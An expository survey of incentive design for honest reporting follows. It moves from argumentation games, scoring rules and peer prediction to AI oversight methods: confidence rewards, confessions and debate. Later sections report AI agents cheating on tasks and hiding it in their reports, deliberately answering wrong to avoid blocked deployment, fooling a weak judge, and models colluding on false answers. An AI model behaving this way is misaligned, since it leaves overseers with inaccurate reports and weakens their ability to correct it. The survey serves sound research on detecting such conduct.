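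Even when every argument has been disclosed, people who must agree on a verdict can still have a reason to lie. Awad and colleagues consider jurors who see the same arguments but may disagree about which to accept, and who can misreport their judgments to influence the group's. They analyze three ways of combining the judgments into a result that contradicts no juror's judgment, and find that jurors can gain by lying under all three for most of the preferences studied. Under the most cautious method, though, a juror who gains by lying also makes the others better off.

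### Disputes in which the players take turns

People in real disputes can usually wait to hear the other side before deciding what to reveal. In strategic argumentation, which Governatori and colleagues also study, two players take turns adding their private arguments to a common pool. The proponent wants the judge to accept a particular argument, and the opponent wants to prevent it. Each player must achieve her aim, at least temporarily, by the end of her turn, or she loses.

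Even finding out whether a player has a move that works can be hard. Under grounded acceptance, she can quickly check any one set of arguments, but each additional argument she holds doubles the number of sets she could play. The problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

This difficulty doesn't reliably protect honesty. An agent with hundreds of arguments may be unable to work out which ones to hide, while revealing them all takes no calculation. But many cases can still be easy, as in voting. The defense lawyer in the trial had only to notice that one fact helped the prosecutor. Players in strategic argumentation also have to solve the problem just to take part, so its difficulty doesn't by itself favor those who play fairly.

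Computational difficulty discourages cheating only if cheating is harder than ordinary play. In *Resistance to Corruption of Strategic Argumentation*, Maher (2016) applies this test to collusion, where the players secretly arrange for one of them to win, and espionage, where one player secretly learns the other's arguments. Maher calls a player honest if she tries to win using only what the play has revealed. She may still withhold as many arguments as she likes, so honesty in this sense does not require disclosure.

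*Corruption and Audit in Strategic Argumentation* (Maher, 2020) gives an example of collusion that the earlier analysis would have missed. Normally, the proponent states her main argument, the opponent defeats it, the proponent defends it, and the opponent wins by defeating the defense. If the opponent wants to lose, she can use her first turn to add an unnecessary argument that defeats her own later reply. This breaks no rule, but it leaves her with no answer when the proponent defends the main argument.

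Maher's remedy is to audit the moves and prohibit any argument that a player could drop from a move while still achieving their aim for that turn. This doesn't disadvantage a player who wants to win, because Maher proves that every move with surplus arguments has a smaller version that always does at least as well. A stricter standard, requiring the fewest arguments possible, would be unfair. In one of Maher's examples, the opponent can answer two arguments either with a single argument that defeats both or with a separate argument against each. The stricter standard would require the single argument, which loses because the proponent can defeat it, even though the pair would win.

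To pass the audit, colluders have to find a sequence of moves that each look sensible and that leave the intended loser with no reply. Maher proves that this is harder in the worst case than playing fairly, assuming, as most complexity theorists do, that certain classes of problems are distinct. A spy has to find a winning strategy, which is PSPACE-complete and, on the same assumption, harder still.

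The audit conflicts with Fan and Toni's idea of honesty. A thorough agent would often fail Maher's standard by saying more than it needed to. The standard suits opponents who should be trying to win, such as two lawyers, but it would defeat the purpose of an inquiry.

It also can't catch all collusion. In Maher's simplest example, the opponent has two possible replies to the main argument, one of which wins and the other loses. A fair player can't tell which will win, because that depends on which arguments the proponent still holds, so no reasonable standard could forbid either reply. Colluders who have compared their arguments can choose the outcome they want. Maher concludes that computational difficulty must discourage the remaining collusion, but a game this small requires almost no computation.

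## Paying for reports that can be checked, and for reports that cannot

A designer who can find out the truth, even late or only some of the time, can pay each agent according to how well its report matched the facts. This is simpler than restricting what agents may argue.

### Forecasts

Suppose a town asks a forecaster how likely it is to rain on the day of the summer fair, and she believes the chance is 0.7. The town will see whether it rains, but one day's weather can't show whether 0.7 was the right number. The town therefore needs a payment rule that makes 0.7 her best report. Such a rule, called a proper scoring rule, pays a forecaster the most, on average, when she reports the probability she believes.

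The town could simply charge the forecaster the distance between her forecast and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. This payment isn't proper, because she does best by exaggerating. If she believes the chance of rain is 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 costs her 0.42 on average, while a forecast of 1 costs her only 0.30.

Glenn Brier proposed a better charge for weather forecasts in 1950, which squares the distance. A forecast of q costs (1 − q)² if it rains and q² if it doesn't. If she believes that the chance of rain is p, she expects to pay

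p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Her report doesn't affect the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when q = p. With a belief of 0.7, she expects to pay 0.21 if she reports 0.7, 0.25 if she reports 0.5, and 0.30 if she reports 1. Only her own report and the weather affect the charge, so reporting her true belief is a dominant strategy.

The logarithmic rule is one of many other proper scoring rules. It charges a forecaster −ln of the probability she gave to what happened, so she pays an infinite amount if something she called impossible happens. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, compare this rule with two others, including a version of Brier's, and find that none is clearly best. They also point out that all such rules rely on agents caring only about their average payment. People who dislike risk will distort their reports,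 but the designer can correct for this by paying them in tickets for a lottery with a single prize.

### When the forecaster cares about the decision

Suppose the forecaster also rents out marquees. The town charges her $1,000 times her Brier score, and it will rent a marquee from her, at a $50 profit to her, if she forecasts a chance of rain of 0.8 or more. If she believes the chance is 0.7, reporting 0.8 costs her an extra $1,000 × 0.1² = $10 on average and earns her $50, so she exaggerates. She will do so whenever her belief is below 0.8 by less than √(50/1,000), or about 0.22. Charging a hundred times as much would shrink this gap to about 0.02, but no charge would close it completely, because exaggerating costs her almost nothing when her belief is close enough to 0.8.

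A different problem arises when the decision determines whether anyone learns the truth. Miller and colleagues mention an admissions committee member who can in effect veto a student, so she can always make her rating match the outcome by giving a bad one. Suppose a college admits students if she puts their chance of graduating at 0.8 or more, and penalizes her by the Brier score for those it admits. An honest forecast of 0.85 brings an average penalty of about 0.13, but she can avoid any penalty by reporting 0.79, because the college then rejects the student and never learns whether the student would have graduated.

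The college could fix this by admitting a random tenth of the students she rates below 0.8 and multiplying her charge for them by ten. Her average charge would then equal the ordinary Brier score, whatever she reported. But the college would have to admit some students it expects to fail, and a committee member who wants a particular student to get in would still have a reason to misreport.

### Occasional checks

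Some facts can be checked at any time, but checking them is expensive. If a lie gains an agent 1 and the designer checks 5% of reports, a fine of F makes the lie worth 1 − 0.05F, so the fine must be at least 20, and slightly more for the agent to strictly prefer honesty. If the agent can't pay more than 10, the designer has to check at least a tenth of reports. If checks miss one lie in five, the minimum fine at the 5% rate rises to 25. Instead of fining liars, the designer could pay a bonus of 20 for each report that passes a check, but this would cost her an average of 1 per honest report.

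A client can save money by checking only the reports that someone might want to fake. The builder in the earlier example had no reason to say falsely that the ground was unsound, so his client could trust that answer. She has to keep what she will check secret until he has reported. She also has to look for relevant facts that he left out, which is usually harder than checking what he said.

### Checking one report against another

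Often nobody will ever learn the truth, or there is no objective fact, as with the quality of a meal. Miller and colleagues designed peer prediction for such cases. It uses a proper scoring rule to score each agent's report as a forecast of another agent's report.

Suppose Ada and Ben eat separately at a new restaurant, and a website asks each whether the meal was good. In this example, which uses Miller and colleagues' numbers, the restaurant is equally likely to be excellent or mediocre. An excellent restaurant serves a good meal 85% of the time and a mediocre one 45%, so 65% of meals are good overall. If Ada's meal was good, there is a 71% chance that Ben's was too. If hers was bad, the chance that his was good is 54%.

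Paying Ada to agree with Ben would not work. Even after a bad meal, she thinks Ben probably had a good one, so she would say "good". The website instead converts her report into a forecast of Ben's, 0.71 if she says "good" and 0.54 if she says "bad", and scores that forecast with the logarithmic rule. If Ben is honest, her average scores are:

| | Ada says "good" | Ada says "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| **Her meal was good** | −0.60 | −0.67 |
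| **Her meal was bad** | −0.76 | −0.69 |

Honesty is better for Ada in both rows. She doesn't have to calculate anything, as long as she trusts the website to do it properly. The website can add a constant so that the scores aren't negative, and multiply them to give her enough reason to pay attention to the food. Multiplying the scores can also outweigh a stake in the outcome. If Ada is a friend of the owner and would gain 1 from giving a good review, multiplying by 15 is enough to keep her honest. This never quite worked on the marquee owner, but it works on Ada because she has only two possible reports and lying after a bad meal always loses her the same amount.

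However, honesty is now only an equilibrium, meaning that each does best to be honest if the other is. If Ben always says "good", Ada does best to say "good" too, and each then scores −0.34, compared with an average of −0.63 when both are honest. They would therefore earn more by always saying "good", and would not have to judge the food.

Miller and colleagues suggest several defenses. With three or more raters, the website can subtract from each rater's score the score of another rater whose result she can't influence, so that the payments add up to zero. Raters who all say "good" every time then get zero. But equally skilled honest raters also average zero, so honesty still doesn't pay more and takes more effort. The website can also wait until the reports are in before deciding whom to compare with whom, or bring in an outside expert when the ratings look suspicious.

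The method also requires that the website know how likely each kind of restaurant and meal is, and that Ada hold the same beliefs. If she knows something else about Ben, such as that he dislikes spicy food, she may misreport her own meal to bring the website's forecast closer to hers.

### Making the uninformative equilibrium pay less

In 2004, Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, which doesn't require the designer to know these probabilities. Each participant gives an answer and forecasts how others will answer. The more common an answer is relative to the average forecast, the more it earns. A proper scoring rule rewards the forecasts.

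Suppose the restaurant is mediocre and a large crowd eats there, so 55% have a bad meal. Diners who had a bad meal expect 46% of the others to say "bad", and diners who had a good meal expect 29%. The average forecast, using the geometric mean as Prelec does, is 37%. "Bad" is therefore surprisingly common and earns ln(0.55/0.37), or about 0.38, while "good" earns −0.30. At an excellent restaurant, "good" would be surprisingly common. A diner who had a bad meal doesn't know which kind of restaurant she is in, but she expects to earn 0.15 by saying "bad" and −0.19 by saying "good".

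If everyone said "good" and predicted that everyone would, the answer would earn 0 because it would be no more common than predicted. Honest answers earn about 0.08 on average, so honesty earns more overall if the forecasts count for less than the answers. The drawback is that Prelec's guarantee requires an infinite number of participants, according to *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021).

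Two people are enough if they answer several similar questions. In a rule that Dasgupta and Ghosh introduced in 2013, Ada and Ben each review several restaurants, some of which they both visited. The website pays them when they agree about a restaurant they both visited, and charges them the same amount when their reviews of two different restaurants agree. If both are honest, they agree about a shared restaurant 62.5% of the time and about different ones 54.5% of the time, so on average they earn 0.08 of the payment for one agreement. If both always say "good", they always agree in both cases, so the charge cancels the payment and they earn nothing.

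Ada must not know which restaurants they share. If she did, she could say "good" about those and "bad" about the others, and earn 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30.

*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) extends this approach to questions with more than two possible answers. In its design, no equilibrium pays more than honesty, and any strategy that ignores the food pays less. Yuqing Kong's *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) goes further by making honesty a dominant strategy, and four shared restaurants are enough when questions have two possible answers.

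Kong's payment is based on the quantity

P(both good) × P(both bad) − P(only Ada good) × P(only Ben good).

With honest reports, this is 0.4625 × 0.1625 − 0.1875² = 0.04. If Ada says "good" with probability a after a good meal and b after a bad one, the quantity is multiplied by a − b, whatever Ben does. The website estimates it twice, from separate sets of restaurants, and pays Ada in proportion to the product of the two estimates. Her average payment is therefore multiplied by (a − b)², which is at most 1. Honesty gives 1, but so does always saying the opposite of the truth. If Ben always says "good", the quantity is zero and Ada earns nothing however she reports.

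All these designs assume that the meals are the only thing the two reports could have in common. Suppose half the restaurants have tablecloths, and both diners say "good" whenever they see one. They will always agree about shared restaurants and will agree about different ones half the time, so Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule will pay them 0.50 instead of 0.08. Peer prediction rewards people for reporting whatever their peers report, even if the designer wanted to know something else.

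### Training language models to state their confidence

Developers often train language models on questions with known answers, giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Answering "I don't know" also earns 0, so guessing never scores worse, and there is no penalty for sounding sure.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state an answer and its confidence that the answer was right. They then subtracted the Brier score for that confidence from the usual reward. If an answer has probability p of being right, a model that reports p earns on average

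p − p(1 − p) = p².

This rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. Accuracy was 63.0% with the usual reward and 62.1% with the combined one. The average gap between confidence and accuracy, measured over groups of answers with similar confidence, was 0.37 with the usual reward and 0.03 with the combined one. Asking the model trained on the usual reward to think about its uncertainty reduced its gap only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

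On six other sets of questions, the gap was 0.21, which is still large but smaller than the 0.46 for the usual reward and the 0.40 for the model before training. The model also sometimes assigned high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another.

Rewarding only honest confidence would let a model get a perfect score by giving wrong answers with zero confidence. Under the Brier score, an honest model's expected penalty is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that its answer is right. This is 0.21 for an answer that is 70% likely to be right, but zero for an answer that is certain to be wrong. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that models learn to give wrong answers in this way. The table gives the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model on questions similar to those Damani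 and colleagues used.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When the Brier score counts double, an honest model earns p(2p − 1), which is negative if p is below ½, so it does better to give up on questions it will probably get wrong. Accuracy did fall most steeply on the hard questions. On one set of mathematics problems, the same reward reduced accuracy to almost zero, even on easy problems that the model could otherwise solve about half the time. By the end of training, models sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. If the Brier score has a weight of k, the incentive to give up disappears only when k is at most 1. Fan and Toni's honesty reward similarly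 needs an upper limit, because agents would otherwise invent objections.

Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to a type of exam that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for no answer and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong one. A student should answer only if she thinks her chance of being right is above t. With t at 0.75, for example, a wrong answer loses 3 points. They prove that a weighted average of such exams, over all values of t, rewards both honesty and effort. With weights of 2(1 − t), the average is Damani and colleagues' reward.

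A single reward can therefore make a model both accurate and honest about its confidence, at least in theory. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that training makes this harder, because changes that improve a model's accuracy can conflict with changes that improve its calibration. The paper separates the two objectives and reports the best calibration of the methods it compares, with accuracy similar to that of ordinary training. This is evidence that separate utilities make training work better, but not that they are the only way to get the incentives right. *RL-ARC* (2026), for example, still uses the combined reward. Both approaches keep the reward for honest confidence from influencing which answer the model chooses, and both need an answer key.

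### Peer prediction between models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, did without the answer key. Several models answer the same question, and a separate small model, which they call the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer is, before and after reading another's. The second model earns

log P(first answer | second answer) − log P(first answer).

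The idea is that someone who understands a problem can help others predict both the right answer and the mistakes people will make, and that a misleading answer helps them less. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if everyone starts with the same beliefs, and that no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher average reward.

To test this, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the preferences of a judge 50 times the expert's size worked less well.

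In Qiu and colleagues' tests, small experts often worked better than large ones. Their explanation is that an expert that can't solve a problem relies more on the answers it reads, so a false answer harms its predictions more. The results also varied by subject. Across areas of mathematics, average scores rose with accuracy (a correlation of 0.80), but for general knowledge the correlation was −0.56, so less accurate models tended to score higher.

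The method is also vulnerable to collusion. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest answers scored higher when one participant was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three were. With a much smaller expert, honest answers mostly still scored higher. The theory assumes that the expert's predictions reflect how answers are actually distributed, but a fixed model's predictions don't account for what the participants have agreed to say. If they all give the same false answer, each copy makes the others easier to predict.

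This experiment suggests that a reward designed for honesty can do better than a judge's approval. But the honesty reward replaced approval instead of being added to it, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent needs two utilities.

### Confessions

A model's own conduct is harder to check this way, because no other model saw what it did. Coding agents already report on their work, but they are less open when they have cheated. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 cases in which agents from five models had cheated. In 97% of them, the agent recognized in its reasoning that its actions conflicted with its instructions, but only 55% of the reports disclosed this even partly. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared 44 model versions on tasks with a faulty test. Agents that hadn't cheated mentioned the problem in about 83% of their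 reports, while agents that had cheated mentioned it in about 51%.

Asking an agent for a separate report may not help if the agent isn't rewarded for reporting honestly. In *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026), a model filled in a structured record of its conduct alongside its answer, and the record mirrored what was already in the answer.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that rewards a model for confessing honestly. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking has answered, a system message asks it for a confession, in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, reports whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and this score has no effect on the reward for the answer. A model that cheated can therefore admit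 it and earn the confession reward without losing anything it gained by cheating. Fan and Toni instead compensate an agent for what it loses by being honest.

In tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. The 4.4% is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If it had misbehaved in a fifth of all cases, for example, it would have failed to confess in 22% of the cases in which it misbehaved.

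One experiment used a weak judge for both rewards. The task was to write sentences of specified lengths, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have twelve words, and the judge became worse at detecting failures. But the model's confessions became more accurate during training, until it admitted nearly all its failures.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains this by comparing the model's two choices. On a hard programming task, the model might have a 10% chance of writing a correct solution and a 50% chance of fooling the judge with a fake one, so faking has the higher expected reward. When it is then asked to confess, a false denial might still have a 50% chance of fooling the judge. But if the model confesses honestly, it can easily point to the trick it used, and the judge can easily confirm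 it. Honesty has the higher expected reward as long as the judge is more likely to accept a true confession than a false one.

That condition is plausible for crude cheating but may not hold for subtle cheating. Suppose a judge would notice hidden tampering once in 1,000 times but would misunderstand an honest explanation of it once in 20. The model would then do better to confess to something minor and leave out the tampering. Barak and colleagues' follow-up tests include a possible example. When told that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment, the model sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose. It often admitted that the answers were wrong without saying why it had given them. Its confessions on this test appeared to get worse with training, although they improved on most others. Barak and colleagues also note that a model may answer the questions in the confession form honestly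 without revealing problems the questions don't cover.

The weak-judge experiment is good evidence that a separate reward can keep a report honest while the main answer gets worse. It is less clear how much the separation contributes, since confessions are also easier to check than answers. The control model that OpenAI describes had no confession training. A better test of the separation would compare against a model that was also trained to confess, but lost some of its task reward when it admitted to cheating.

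The separation also applies only to the rewards used in training. OpenAI wants to use confessions to monitor models after release, and a developer that reads about serious misconduct will presumably retrain or withdraw the model. A model that cared about this would have a stake in what people did with its report, like the forecaster with marquees to rent.

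## Debates in which the judge's choice of winner is the only reward

In the debates that Irving and colleagues proposed, the debaters' utility depends only on whether they win. Unlike the marquee owner, who exaggerated her forecast because she profited from the town's decision, they have no stake in what is decided. They also choose which answer to defend, and both may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a claim it knows to be false. Honesty is therefore the best strategy only if the judge tends to pick the honest debater.

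### Lying and refuting

Irving and colleagues assume that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. In a version of one of their examples, Alice says that there are 78,500 prime numbers below a million. There are 78,498, but the judge can't count them. Alice also has to say how many are below 500,000, which gives a count for each half of the range. At least one of these counts must be wrong. Bob says which one, and Alice has to split that half in the same way. After about 20 steps they reach a single number, and Alice is wrong about whether it is prime. The judge only has to add, subtract and test one number, and she never has to trust Bob. If Alice had given the right count at the start, Bob could not have won. Irving and colleagues show that, with enough steps and perfect play, a judge who can do only quick calculations could settle any problem in PSPACE this way.

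If the two debaters are equally capable, each can win half the time, so an equilibrium strategy has to win at least half the time against every opponent. If an honest debater beats any liar in 60% of debates, lying can't be part of an equilibrium, because a liar wins only 40% against honesty. If some lie beats the truth in 60% of debates, honesty can't be part of an equilibrium, and the debaters will compete to find the most convincing lies. Each debater wins half its debates in both cases, so the designer can't tell from the rewards whether the debaters are being honest or lying.

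The assumption could fail if the judge refuses to give up a belief or if the argument depends on concepts she doesn't have. It could also fail if a liar builds an argument whose flaw even the opponent can't find, which researchers call an obfuscated argument.

Irving and colleagues tested a small version of the game with images of handwritten digits. One debater argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels, which they couldn't fake, to a judge who couldn't see the image. The judge was a program that had learned to recognize digits from a few random pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six pixels chosen by the debaters, when the liar had to name its false digit in advance. When any mistake by the judge counted as a win for the liar, the judge was right 74.4% of the time. The debaters were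 search programs that could try out moves on the judge, so the experiment tests what the rules reward, not what a model would learn from them.

Rewarding only wins can also encourage a losing debater to mislead the judge, which Irving and colleagues compare to a losing Go player starting a large fight. Suppose a debater expects to lose narrowly if it stays honest, but a misleading claim would give it a 30% chance of a narrow win and a 70% chance of a heavy loss. If only winning counts, it should make the claim. Suppose the judge instead gives scores between −1 and 1, with −0.2 for the narrow loss, 0.2 for the narrow win and −0.8 for the heavy loss. Honesty then has an expected score of −0.2 and the misleading claim −0.5, so the debater does better by staying honest. However, the judge has to assess how well each side did, which is harder than picking a winner.

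*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) considers debaters who care slightly about whether the judge is right. They answer in turn, each hearing the earlier answers. If they all agree, the judge accepts their answer and picks the winner at random. Suppose there are two debaters and the truth is slightly easier to argue for than the falsehood. The second debater will tell the truth, because it wins outright if the first lied and has an even chance if the first told the truth. The first debater can foresee this, so it tells the truth too. Both do so even if they would slightly prefer the judge to be wrong. If the falsehood is slightly easier to argue for, both state the falsehood, even if they would slightly prefer the judge to be right.

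With a third debater, the answer with more supporters wins, so a slight advantage in arguing for the truth no longer matters. The debaters' small preference about what the judge concludes then decides which answer they all give. If all three slightly prefer the judge to be wrong, they all state the falsehood.

### The judge's final belief

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a model in which one can calculate when the truth wins. The question has an answer between 0 and 1, such as how likely it is that a bridge is safe. In the answering phase, two debaters who know all the facts state their answers, a₁ and a₂, at the same time. In the argument phase, they take turns revealing facts, up to N each. The model leaves out lies about these facts, because the judge can check any one of them and penalize a debater whose opponent has pointed out a lie.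 She updates her belief correctly on each fact but ignores the debaters' reasons for choosing it. If her final belief is b, the first debater's utility is

u₁ = |b − a₂| − |b − a₁|,

which is the rival's distance from the judge's belief minus its own. The second debater gets −u₁.

Suppose a bridge is safe only if both of its cables are sound. The judge thinks each cable is sound with probability ½, so her initial belief that the bridge is safe is ¼. Both cables are sound, so the true answer is 1. The first debater, who is honest, answers 1, and the second answers ½. Each may reveal one fact. The first reveals that one cable is sound, which raises the judge's belief to ½. The second reveals the color of the paint, which leaves her belief at ½, so the honest debater gets 0 − ½ = −½. With one fact each, ½ is the best answer either debater could give. With two facts each, the honest debater could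 reveal that both cables are sound, raise the judge's belief to 1 and get ½.

Kovařík and Carey prove that the truth wins whenever the answer depends on no more facts than each debater can reveal. With even one more fact, this guarantee can fail. If a safe bridge has ten cables and each debater can reveal nine facts, the judge ends up giving the bridge a ½ probability of being safe. That probability would be only 0.01 if she had initially thought each cable had a 1% chance of being sound. The honest debater is at a disadvantage because it has to prove that all ten cables are sound, while its opponent only has to avoid helping.

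On other questions, the judge stays confused. Suppose each line of a ten-line calculation has a 1% chance of containing a sign error, and the result has the wrong sign if the number of errors is odd. When a debater reveals one error, the judge becomes about 92% sure that the result is wrong. After a second error, she is about 93% sure that it is right. She is confident each time, and the debater who can reveal the last error wins.

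A debater can also stall. If Alice raised many objections to Bali like the one about the passport, Bob would have to spend a turn on each, or several if the answers were complicated. An honest debater who needs K turns to make its case, and k turns to answer each of d distractions, needs K + dk turns. If the judge loses patience before then, she goes with her first impression.

Kovařík and Carey suggest a test for such problems. If a debater's utility depends heavily on whether it speaks first or last, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. The sign errors would fail this test, but the bridge with two cables would pass it, because the judge ends at ½ whoever goes first. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that a debate tracks the truth.

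Debates are easier to analyze when the facts are independent pieces of evidence, like the pros and cons of a car. Each fact then multiplies the judge's odds by a fixed amount, both debaters show their strongest facts, and the order makes no difference. The judge's error comes from the evidence that the debaters had no time to show. Suppose one side has three facts that each multiply the odds in its favor by 4, and the other has thirty that each multiply them by 1.5. If each side may show only three, the judge ends with odds of about 19 to 1 for the first side, although all the evidence together favors the second by about 3,000 to 1.

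The error shrinks faster if some facts matter much less than others. Kovařík and Carey consider a version in which each argument reveals one binary digit of a fact, and the i-th fact can change the answer by at most L/2ⁱ. After N arguments each, the error is at most L/2ᵏ, where k is √N rounded down, so 25 arguments each bring it to at most L/32.

### What a reply leaves unsaid

The judge in this model takes each fact at face value, even though a debater with something to hide chose half of them. A designer can improve on this by changing how the judge decides. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2000) looks for the best decision rule when the judge has time to hear only two arguments.

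In one model, five aspects of a question each support one of two sides, and the side with at least three is right. The debaters know all five. They can't lie, and they can't raise an aspect that supports the other side. There are 32 possible combinations, and the best debate rule is the one that picks the wrong side in the fewest.

| Who speaks | Rule | Wrong results out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One debater, two arguments | Any two aspects win | 10 |
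| One debater, two arguments | Two aspects win only if both are from 1, 2 and 3, or they are 4 and 5 | 4 |
| Both at once, one argument each | Best possible rule | 5 |
| One replies to the other | Best possible rule | 3 |

In the first row, the judge takes the arguments literally and counts them. A debater with only two favorable aspects can always show both and win. The second rule prevents most of these wins. A debater with three favorable aspects always has at least two in the same group, but a debater with two may have one in each.

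When one debater replies to the other, an optimal rule specifies which replies work against which arguments:

| First debater raises | Second debater wins only by replying with |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

If the first debater raises aspect 1 and the second replies with aspect 3, each side has one argument. But the second debater would have won by replying with aspect 2 if it had supported him, so the judge can infer that it supports the first debater. The first debater then has two aspects and needs only one of the remaining two. If these are equally likely to support either side, he is right with probability ¾, and he wins under the rule. The rule works because the judge also learns from what a debater could have said and didn't. It also treats arguments of equal weight unequally, since whichever of aspects 1 and 3 is raised first wins against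 the other.

People seem to choose counterarguments partly by how they relate to the opponent's argument. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students to imagine arguing that education has improved in most capital cities, after an opponent has shown that it got worse in Bangkok. The students could reply with evidence from Manila, Mexico City, Cairo or Brussels. Half of the 38 students chose Manila, and no more than 21% chose any other city. When the opponent's city was Amsterdam, 78% of a second group chose Brussels. A city's location doesn't affect the quality of the evidence, but a listener may take a reply about Cairo as an admission that Manila supports the other side. The samples were small, and Glazer and Rubinstein ask for more experiments.

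They also mention a debate that never produces a wrong result, which they set aside because they wanted to study arguments and counterarguments. The first debater names three aspects that he says support him, without having to prove any of them. The second wins only by proving that one of the three doesn't support the first. If the first debater is right, he can name three aspects that do support him, but otherwise any three he names will include one that doesn't, and his opponent can prove it. The judge has to verify only one aspect. Bob's reply to Alice's count of the primes uses the same idea, in that a debater makes a claim too large to check and the opponent picks out the part that is false.

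### Thirty-two examples against eight

Heckett and Conitzer study a judge who wants to know which side has more evidence but has no time to look at most of it. In their example, a politician wonders whether increases in the minimum wage have usually gone with higher or lower productivity. She believes there have been 40 increases, 32 pointing one way and 8 the other, but she doesn't know which way the 32 point. Two economists know all the cases, and each wants her to accept his side. She has time to check eight examples, so she asks each economist for four. An economist who submits a false example loses at once.

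Both economists can easily find four examples, so the judge learns nothing if she takes them at face value. But the economist with 32 examples can choose four in far more ways than his rival. The judge can exploit this by preferring certain answers for reasons unrelated to wages, such as the number of letters in a country's name.

Suppose she takes every set of four examples that either economist might submit and announces a random ranking of all these answers. Whoever submits the higher-ranked answer wins. Each economist then has a dominant strategy, which is to submit the highest-ranked answer available to him. The stronger side can choose among

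(32 × 31 × 30 × 29) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 35,960

sets of four, and the weaker side among (8 × 7 × 6 × 5) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 70. Each of these 36,030 answers is equally likely to rank highest, so the wrong side wins with probability 70/36,030, or about 1 in 515. The same calculation shows how quickly the error falls as she asks for more examples.

| Examples each must show | Stronger side's choices | Weaker side's choices | Chance that the wrong side wins |
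|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 8 | 20% |
| 2 | 496 | 28 | 5.3% |
| 3 | 4,960 | 56 | 1.1% |
| 4 | 35,960 | 70 | 0.19% |

If the side that should win has m possible answers and the other side has n, a random ranking errs with probability n/(m + n). When the debaters don't know each other's options, no rule can do much better in every case. Heckett and Conitzer construct debates in which every rule errs with probability at least n/(2m), which is more than half the error rate of a random ranking.

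If the debaters do know each other's options, as the two economists would, the politician can reduce the error to at most 0.000035. She highlights about 0.45% of the possible answers at random, and a highlighted answer beats any that isn't. For each pair of highlighted answers, she picks the winner in advance by coin toss. The weaker side will usually have no highlighted answer, while the stronger side will have about 162. Even if the weaker side has one, each of the 162 has an even chance of beating it, so the stronger side almost certainly has a winning reply, but it has to know what its rival might submit to find it. With this method, the error falls faster than any fixed power of n/m as the stronger side's advantage grows.

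These rules are nearly perfect, but Heckett and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a debate has a rule with no errors is NP-complete, both when the debaters know each other's options and when they don't. Calculating the error of a given rule is much easier and takes time polynomial in the size of the debate's description. Even that can be too long when the description is enormous. The politician's ranking, for example, would cover about 129 million combinations of an economist and a set of four cases.

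Neither economist is fully honest, since each hides every example that hurts his side. The politician still gets the right answer, because the truth determines how many examples each economist has. The method therefore depends on the right side having more examples. If an industry had paid for dozens of weak studies supporting the wrong side, the random ranking would favor that side just as reliably.

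### Debates without evidence

The politician could rely on her rule because the economists couldn't invent cases. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) prove in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* that when the messages in a debate are cheap talk, a zero-sum reward guarantees the judge nothing beyond what she could have worked out without the debate.

The reason is easiest to see when both debaters know the answer and have fixed sides. One says that a piece of work contains an error, and the other says that it doesn't. A liar can say anything that an honest debater can, and the judge will react in the same way. The contest to persuade her is therefore the same game whether or not there is an error. In a zero-sum game, each side's chance of winning is the same in every equilibrium. So given the same background information, the judge will decide that there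 is an error just as often when the work is sound as when it is faulty, and listening to the debate doesn't help her.

Chen and colleagues more cautiously say that one equilibrium always has uninformative messages, and that studies in which debate helped may have reached a better one. But no better equilibrium exists if the sides are fixed, both debaters know the answer, and nothing stops a liar from saying what an honest debater would say. Where debate helps, at least one of these conditions must fail, or the debaters must not be playing an equilibrium. Irving and colleagues let debaters choose their sides, so both can state the truth, but without evidence they could just as well agree on a falsehood.

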